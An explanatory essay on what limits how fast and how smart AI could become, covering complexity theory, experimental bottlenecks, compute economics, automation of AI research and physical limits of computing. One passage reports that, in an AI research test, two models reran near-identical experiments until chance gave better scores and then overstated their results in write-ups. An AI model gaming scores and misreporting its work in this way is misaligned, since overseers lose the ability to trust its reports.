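Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The school method needs about n³ steps for two tables with n rows each, so doubling their size multiplies the work by eight. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Czech news report, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. With the best method, doubling the size would multiply the work by only about 4.8. OpenAI also found the exact limit for the Fourier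 transform, which is common in signal processing. How much either result speeds up real programs will depend on how well the new methods run on chips.

### Would quantum computers help?

Yampolskiy thought that most limits of this kind apply only to present-day computers, and that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine could avoid them. Quantum computers use physical states that combine many possibilities, and for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, they need exponentially fewer steps than the best known ordinary methods. But when a problem has no pattern to exploit, the best possible quantum method takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, so 2^n becomes 2^(n/2). That doubles the number of choices the computer can handle, just as the clerk's method does, but the work still grows exponentially, and quantum computers still can't solve undecidable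 problems.

A theorem from November 2026 narrows the hope further. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured it in 2009. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, credit the proof to David Turturean, who used a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence together with an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem concerns how many bits a computer has to read from a long random string to answer a yes-or-no question about it. For most strings, an ordinary computer needs at most polynomially more reads than a quantum one. For example, if the quantum computer needs 100 reads, the ordinary one might need a million, but not 2^100.

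The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree at most twice the number of reads. Turturean's proof shows that if such a polynomial varies much from one string to another, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the most influential of the remaining bits, and so on until the unread bits hardly affect the answer.

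Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that most experts had not expected speedups of this kind to exist, and that the theorem does not undermine quantum computing in general. Factoring is unaffected because its quantum algorithm exploits a repeating pattern, which random bits lack. The hardest problems in NP are a bigger difficulty for Yampolskiy's argument because, as Blanc and colleagues point out, they still appear to be hard for quantum computers as well as ordinary ones after decades of work.

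### Telling a faster mind from a smarter one

All of this assumes that people can tell speed from cleverness, which Hutter found surprisingly hard to do. He considered two programs that give the same answer to every question, one sooner than the other, and gave no simple answer to whether the faster one is more intelligent. Some programs also give better answers the longer they run, so running them faster gives better answers in the same time. But Hutter noted that on realistic learning problems, these programs usually stop improving before they reach the best answer.

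Hutter preferred to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between zero and one, is its average performance over all possible environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent named AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. Tic-tac-toe also has a maximum, perfect play, which is easy to learn, and two players who reach it can differ only in speed. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would mean searching every possible game to the end. Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum for intelligence in general, but he could not rule it out.

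His discussion suggests a practical test. If people are close to the maximum, other minds can outdo us mainly by being faster or having more information, so we could record a fast mind, play the recording in slow motion and follow what it did. If the mind was much smarter than us, slow motion would not help, just as a dog would learn nothing about chess from watching a game at half speed. The test could mislead, though, because a very efficient mind might compress its information, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

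Hutter also considered a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. He suspected that even a very fast mind can work out only so much from limited information. If its surroundings speed up instead, the mind makes better-informed decisions but has less time to consider them. Hutter compared this to slow colleagues suddenly starting to reply quickly.

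## The case that the outside world sets the pace

Thinking faster or better stops helping when the next step depends on something outside the mind. Some people argue that the pace of science and technology depends more on waiting for experiments, construction and computers than on a shortage of ideas.

### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he attacked a scenario popular among believers in the singularity, in which a machine smarter than people takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and works out how to design proteins within a few more hours. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building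 more advanced ones. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human machine appearing on 12 February 2045 and answered that "not much" would happen the next day.

He thought the scenario confused intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything published, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

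Fast simulations don't remove the need for slow experiments. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, pointed out that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers still have to test it against the real thing at the real thing's speed. He acknowledged that simulations help researchers choose the most promising experiments.

Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has since come true. Biologists had worked for fifty years on predicting the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, released in 2020, does this for most proteins in minutes or hours. But AlphaFold could replace new experiments only because it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

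Kelly had no doubt that a very intelligent machine would speed up science. His argument rules out instant progress, but it leaves open whether progress would be twice as fast or fifty times as fast.

### Amodei's limits on returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. To judge what they could achieve, he borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning the benefit of adding a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon.

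He listed five things that could hold a very intelligent system back. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, machinery and people can only work so fast, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. If a small error in measuring the weather doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about 20 days to the forecast. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and the duty not to harm people. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

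Amodei argued that most of the limits he listed would loosen with time. A clever system could find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. It could also help build a bigger particle collider or improve how doctors run clinical trials. The limits would constrain intelligence at first, but it would increasingly find ways around them, although physical laws would stay fixed.

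For biology, Amodei guessed that such a system could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei thought that hundreds of similar discoveries might be waiting, and that researchers could pursue many of them at once.

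However, he was very sceptical about fitting a century of biology into one year. Experiments have a delay, which he called "latency", and scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Running many experiments in parallel does not remove that delay, just as adding memory chips does not make the first number arrive any sooner.

Amodei's evidence for high returns to intelligence comes mostly from hindsight. A list of successes like CRISPR, which now looks like an obvious missed chance, leaves out the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere. A clever system would have to tell the good ideas from the bad ones in advance. Amodei called his predictions guesses.

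### A drug found with AI

The drug rentosertib shows how much of a real project consists of thinking. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company's chief executive said that it takes 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a drug candidate, and then moves "with the speed of traffic". *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the drug's earlier trial, gives the company's average as 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry.

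Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally precedes approval. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expected approval three to four years after the start of the trial "under favorable conditions". Proffitt reported that the company expects the last patient to join in November 2028, first results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030.

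By that timetable, approval would come nearly eleven years after Insilico identified the protein. If finding the molecule took 18 months of that time, finding it instantly would have shortened the project by only about a seventh.

But biology accounts for only part of the wait. The trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, so each patient must be followed for a year. Enrolment takes more than two years because each centre will recruit, on average, only about one patient every four months. More centres could shorten this stage but would take money and organizing. Some trials also go much faster because the treatment works very well. Amodei noted that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and blamed much of the usual slowness on the need to evaluate drugs that barely work.

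Cleverness could also help without shortening any trial. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If better designers raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, twice as many drugs would reach patients. Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib will be one of them. Its earlier trial gave promising results but lasted only 12 weeks.

### Thinking and computing as substitutes or complements

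AI research should be one of the easiest fields to speed up, because its experiments run on computers rather than on living cells or in particle colliders. But they need a lot of computing power, so researchers who think very fast, like those at the imagined AutomatedCorp, might design much better experiments or might spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1 they are complements, like planes and pilots. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied a standard formula to AI research. If K is the computing available for research, L is the amount of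 thinking, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight computing has, then the effective research effort is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose thinking and computing both start at 1 and have equal weight, so that γ is one half and research effort, F, is 1. Now suppose thinking rises a hundredfold while computing stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, and F is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

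| Thinking multiplied by | F if σ = 0.5 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

The effort in the first column can never exceed 2, and the formula there is exactly Amdahl's law for a job that is half serial.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. σ is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. In this version of the model, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes thinking and computing strong substitutes. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in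 thinking alone would raise research effort about 35 times.

Their second version assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. As the models grow, each experiment needs more computing, so a company with ten times the computing may still be unable to run more of them. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

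The two results therefore have opposite implications, and the data cannot settle which is right. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments, which the second version depends on, never changes in their data. The assumption does less harm to the first version. But if that version were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate of σ, and it did.

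In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) called these findings inconclusive. They also cited an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, far more than the ratio Whitfill and Wu used.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

The value of σ matters because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu showed that if thinking and computing are complements, this loop cannot cause an explosion in AI capability on a fixed stock of chips unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause one. They considered that condition fairly implausible. If thinking and computing are substitutes, an explosion is possible.

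Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They asked how much further improvement follows when a 1% improvement in algorithms raises an AI's abilities and those abilities speed up research. If the answer is more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. They measured abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet this condition. From engineers' reported gains, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own). At that rate, a 1% improvement would lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5% including the original 1%. The estimate is rough, and they thought the true figure had been rising.

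A model that treats research effort as a single quantity implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and instead treats AI research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Progress then requires AI to become able to do more of the tasks, because otherwise the human ones limit the pace of research. It also requires AI to get more research done per unit of computing, because otherwise the same chips are spread more thinly as more tasks are automated.

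Using recent trends, he estimated a return of 3.45 on the first requirement and 1.07 on the second. Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating by itself, and they did in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the second figure mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. But the model counts only the computing that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the computing their experiments use, so the 49% figure does not account for the shortage that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

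### What tests and AI companies have found

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do research from start to finish. They compared the models against a recent training method that people had invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two AI models that had never seen this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent one that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

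This test involved no physical waiting, so the result suggests that weak ideas and weak execution held the models back more than the outside world did. Newer models probably knew the human method from their training data and still failed to match it, which points to execution in particular. But the test covers one invention and a fixed computing budget, and both companies have since released stronger models. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result on two unpublished research papers. Agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected their answers to the research questions.

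AI companies report much more progress on parts of the work. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's production software, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Code is only one part of research, though, and more of it does not always mean more progress. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Amdahl's law would explain this gap. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

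Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and reached level 5 in none of it. The company based its ratings on internal records such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The increase shows a rapid shift in who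 does the work, but handing a task from a person to a machine doesn't necessarily make the project finish sooner.

Choosing what to try next is harder to hand over to AI than coding, but Claude has improved at this too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Better choices would mean fewer wasted experiments, which is one way thinking can substitute for computing.

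Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has defined two ability levels, one for models that could automate AI research and one for models that could accelerate it. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, noted that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither level as reached, and estimated a roughly 30% chance that a crossing would be reported by late 2027. A model below both levels can still speed up its makers' work, and the result does not show whether weak ideas or scarce computing limited Argon.

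Amodei expects a much larger effect soon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026 that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the loop in which AI helps build better AI was getting stronger every month, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. This is a forecast by the head of an AI company, Anthropic, which in August still rated none of its research as fully autonomous.

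The 2025 scenario "AI 2027", co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was bolder still. Whitfill and Wu describe it as projecting superintelligence by 2027 through AI improving itself. A scenario can show how such a feedback loop might run, but it is not evidence that the loop will be strong enough to produce superintelligence. Even if AI can replace human researchers on that schedule, its rate of progress will depend partly on how many experiments it can run.

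## What physics allows: operations per second, heat and the speed of light

Amodei expected most of the limits on a very intelligent system to loosen with time, but not the laws of physics. Those laws limit how many operations a machine can do per second and how much information it can store, and they set a minimum on the heat it gives off when it erases information. Today's computers are so far from these limits that the limits hardly affect chip design. Machines are constrained much sooner by how fast heat can leave through their surfaces and how long signals take to cross them.

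### Energy and steps per second

A computer completes a step by passing from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is the simplest case. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change, as Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998. If E is the system's average energy, counted from the lowest energy it can have, the change takes at least

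t = h / (4E)

where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

The proof treats a quantum state as a combination of parts with definite energies, each behaving like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinct from the original when the hands, each weighted by the size of its part, cancel out. A system with little energy has slow hands, so cancelling takes longer. Margolus and Levitin made this exact with the trigonometric inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0. If x is the angle a hand has turned through, its weighted average after time t is 2πEt/h. When the hands cancel, the weighted averages of cos x and sin x are both zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/(4E).

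One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, therefore allows 6 × 10^33 flips per second. A machine that runs through a long series of different states, instead of flipping between two, can make only half as many changes per second. The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't use it up. Very few systems reach the bound exactly. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), no system can do so if it has some chance, however small, of being in each of its possible states.

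A machine's energy limits its total operations per second, however engineers divide that energy among its parts. If they split it equally among a million parts, each part runs a million times slower and the total stays the same. A designer can therefore concentrate the energy in a few parts for high serial speed or spread it over many slow ones. Materials set a stricter limit on the speed of each part. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, put this limit at about 10^15 changes per second for anything built from molecules, because a faster switch would involve more energy than the chemical bonds that hold it together.

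In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann derived an older, cruder limit by combining Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum rule that a frequency f corresponds to an energy of hf. He concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10^50 for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the quantum relation between energy and time, and the physicist Rolf Landauer, in a remark that Sandberg quotes, criticized people for publishing such rough calculations. Bremermann's argument was weak, but his figure was only four times too low, since the Margolus-Levitin formula gives 4mc²/h for the same mass.

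Even the better bound applies to changes of state, which are not quite the same as steps in a calculation. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum machine whose state is a broad wave spread over many stages of the calculation at once. As the wave moves forward, it still overlaps heavily with its earlier position, so a calculation of any length passes through only about three fully distinct states. The number of steps per second per joule grows without limit as the calculation gets longer, but the machine needs an extra quantum bit for every step. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that setting a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel through it.

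### Storing a bit and erasing it

Memory has a ceiling because a region of limited size and energy has only a limited number of distinguishable states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein published the bound in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For a mass of M kilograms, this comes to 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R, with R in metres. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Sandberg calculated a maximum of 44 bits for a proton and 4 million for a hydrogen atom, which weighs about the same but is far larger. He also pointed out that the thermodynamics of matter and radiation usually gives a much tighter limit, so the Bekenstein bound matters mainly for black holes, which reach it.

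Landauer's principle concerns erasing. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible pasts now lead to the same present. But the microscopic laws of physics also work in reverse, so the difference between the two pasts must survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

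of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Some logical steps erase information too. The AND operation gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so nobody can work out the inputs from an output of 0. NOT loses nothing, because a second NOT restores the original bit.

The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps enough intermediate results to run backwards and then reuses the space. In principle, therefore, computing need not produce any heat. In practice, machines make mistakes, and correcting a mistake is a form of erasing, because it turns several faulty states into one correct state. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculated how much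 disorder these mistakes add. If a small fraction ε of steps goes wrong, each step adds about ε log(1/ε) bits, which the machine must either store or push out as heat. At one error in a million steps, a calculation of a trillion steps adds about 20 million bits. The total grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however reversible the rest of the machine is.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

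In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd, an MIT physicist, calculated what these laws would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to do. If all its mass counted as usable energy, it would have mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. At 6 × 10^33 flips per second for each joule, that gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To estimate the memory, he treated the litre as a box full of radiation with the same total energy and counted its possible states. He got 2.1 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of about 590 million kelvins, and compared the inside of such a machine to a thermonuclear explosion.

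Its serial speed would be far lower than its throughput. Each bit could flip more than 10^19 times a second, but light needs a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit would flip about ten billion times. Most of the work would therefore have to be local. Compressing the machine would shorten this delay, and at the extreme it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It would still do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes. A signal could go round the hole in roughly the time it takes to flip one bit, so the computer would be almost perfectly serial. It would evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds.

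Reilly and Lloyd returned to the black-hole computer in 2025 and concluded that errors probably rule it out. The number of operations a hole does in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its capacity to store the disorder from errors grows only with the square. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole could tolerate only about one error in 2 × 10^15 operations. Extracting the answer from the hole's scrambled radiation might itself take an enormous calculation.

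Errors are also a serious problem for the one-litre version, which Lloyd calculated would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power of the Sun. He also considered a less extreme machine made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each of 10^25 atomic nuclei. At 10^15 flips per second for each bit, it would perform 10^40 operations per second.

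Reilly and Lloyd estimated that all the world's electronic computers together do about 10^21 operations per second. At that rate they would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to match one second of Lloyd's one-litre machine, and about 300 billion years to match one second of the ordinary-matter version. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, they would still need more than ten billion times the age of the universe for the first and about 3 billion years for the second. A single leading AI chip does at least 10^15 multiplications per second, about 35 orders of magnitude fewer than the operations of Lloyd's one-litre machine. Counting each multiplication as a thousand bit flips would reduce the gap to about 32 orders of magnitude.

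Lloyd gave two reasons for the gap. Almost all the energy in a computer stays locked up in the mass of its particles, and chips use many electrons to represent one bit because that makes them reliable and easy to manufacture. He calculated that computers would close the gap in about 250 years if they kept doubling in speed every two years, but he thought this highly unlikely. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reported a shorter forecast of 75 to 80 years from Levitin and his colleague Tommaso Toffoli, who compared machines by operations per unit of energy rather than per kilogram. Aaronson called that extremely optimistic because he did not expect the doubling to last more than another 20 years.

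### Why heat matters first

Landauer's minimum accounts for almost none of the heat in a real chip. For a chip with a billion logic gates, each erasing a bit three billion times a second, the minimum is less than a hundredth of a watt. Real processors give off 100 watts or more. Most of the difference is energy used to switch transistors and, above all, to move data. The table uses figures from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.

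| Action | Energy in joules | Compared with Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit at room temperature, in theory | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Switch one logic gate | 10^-16 or more | 35,000 or more |
| Do one 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Send one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 200 million |
| Read one bit from the main memory chips | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

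By these figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, so fetching data would still make a chip hot even if its arithmetic used no energy.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how heat stopped clock rates from rising. Industry forecasts had expected 10-gigahertz processors, but in 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz one because it would have needed awkward cooling. Power use rises with the square of a circuit's voltage, so for decades engineers controlled heat by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. That stopped working when the insulating layers inside transistors were only a few atoms thick. Since then, chips have had more transistors than they can run at once at full speed, and the idle part is called "dark silicon". Markov also notes that 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance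 chips only boost signals along the wires.

A bigger machine has a harder time getting rid of heat, because its volume grows faster than its surface. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated the largest sphere that can cool itself by glowing. If every cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface can stand a temperature T, the radius is at most

R = 3σT⁴ / P

where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. He took 3,600 kelvins as the highest temperature that molecular matter can survive. With 100 watts in each cubic centimetre, a rough figure for today's processors, the radius could be no more than 29 centimetres. With the much gentler heat of a human brain, it could be two kilometres.

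Some designs can do far more work in total if they run slower and are built larger. Certain nearly reversible circuits give off heat in proportion to the square of their speed. At 3% of full speed, each cubic metre gives off about a thousandth of the heat, so the machine can be a thousand times wider and hold a billion times as many circuits. It then does about 30 million times as much work in total. Pumping coolant through the interior also allows larger machines, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the path of every signal. In Sandberg's example of a sphere with a one-kilometre radius, computing parts could fill well under 1% of the volume at full speed and 86% at 3% of full speed.

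### How the speed of light ties size to speed

Suppose every part of a machine has to send a question to any other part and get the answer back before the machine's next update. With f updates per second, a signal has 1/f seconds to go out and return, so the machine can be at most

c / (2f)

across. In the table, the last two columns compare each machine with the smallest one, assuming that all of them pack their processors equally densely.

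| Updates per second | Greatest width | Processors | Total work per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 m | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 15 m | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 150 m | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 km | 10^18 | 10^12 |

A machine that updates ten times more slowly can be ten times larger in each direction, so it can hold 1,000 times as many processors. Each one works at a tenth of the speed, so together they do 100 times as much work in the same time. If each step uses the same energy, the larger machine gives off 100 times as much heat, but its surface is also 100 times as large, so it needs no better cooling.

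These widths are upper limits, because electronics and cables delay signals much longer in real AI chips and training clusters. But with any technology, a mind whose parts all stay in step must be smaller to run faster. A large, slow mind can do the most thinking in total, though a small, fast one is still better at problems that require one long chain of steps.

### A mind to which light seems slow

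For a mind a million times faster than a person's, a subjective year passes about every 32 seconds. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, not much faster than an airliner. The mind could converse with another in the same building, but a message to the far side of the Earth would take about 19 subjective hours. A connection that carries a gigabyte per second would deliver a kilobyte per subjective second. For a mind a billion times faster than a person's, the same message would take more than two subjective years, and light would cover only 30 centimetres in each subjective second. A figure of three metres, in circulation since 2011, is ten times too high.

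Groups of such minds might diverge, much as languages did when news travelled on foot, because each group would produce new ideas faster than it could share them. They could still cooperate over long distances. A fast mind could slow down or pause until a reply arrived, and one that expected to live a very long time might be willing to wait.

Heat and light delay together limit how fast a single mind could run. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that did the same steps with the same energy per step would use 20 megawatts at a million times the speed. If its parts had to exchange signals about ten times per subjective second, roughly as often as a brain can respond as a whole, it could be at most 15 metres across. About 3 watts would have to leave each square centimetre of its surface, which ordinary cooling can handle. At a billion times the speed, the machine would use 20 gigawatts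 and could be at most 1.5 centimetres across. Nearly 3 billion watts would have to leave each square centimetre, hundreds of thousands of times as much as leaves the same area of the Sun's surface.

Between those two cases, the heat leaving each square centimetre grows with the cube of the speed. It reaches about 100 watts, the level of a hot processor, at roughly three million times human speed. Cutting the energy per step a thousandfold would raise this limit only tenfold. To run at a billion times human speed without exceeding that heat level, the machine would have to use about 30 million times less energy per step. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) put the brain's speed at about 10^16 calculations per second. If that is right, the energy per calculation would be well below Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature, so the machine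 could erase a bit in only about one calculation in 40.

These estimates are rough and assume that the machine copies the brain's steps. A cleverer design that needed a thousandth as many steps for the same thought would give off a thousandth of the heat, and it too could run about ten times faster. By these estimates, cleverness is one of the few ways to gain more speed.

### Computers the size of planets

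Sandberg's 1999 paper sketched three giant computers to see which limit each would reach. One of them, Zeus, is a "Jupiter brain", or planet-sized computer. It is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A much larger diamond sphere would collapse under its own gravity. Each processing unit has only about a hundred links, and 99% of them go to near neighbours, but the wiring for the long links still fills almost the whole interior. The processors form a layer on the surface only 1,350 metres thick, much as the brain's cortex lies over its white matter.

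Each unit is 0.3 millimetres wide, so that light can cross it in one tick, which lasts a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). The layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 units, far fewer than the 5 × 10^37 that Sandberg counted. A signal takes 0.03 seconds, or 30 billion ticks, to travel the radius. To keep errors rare, Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, where it can radiate only 10 billion watts, which limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. If each unit did one operation per tick, Zeus could erase a bit in only about one operation in 200 million, so its computing would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

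A design called Uranos solves the heat problem by spreading its computers around a star in a Dyson sphere, a swarm that collects most of the star's light. At the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, it could erase about 10^13 times as many bits per second as Zeus, but messages between its parts would take 11 minutes on average. The third design, Chronos, is a 100-kilometre ball of matter at least as dense as an atomic nucleus. Nuclear reactions are so fast that only parts smaller than a proton could stay in step. Measured in processing steps, signals would therefore take far longer to cross Chronos than Zeus, even though Chronos is much smaller. Nobody knows whether such dense matter can hold stable structures.

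### Fast parts and a slow whole

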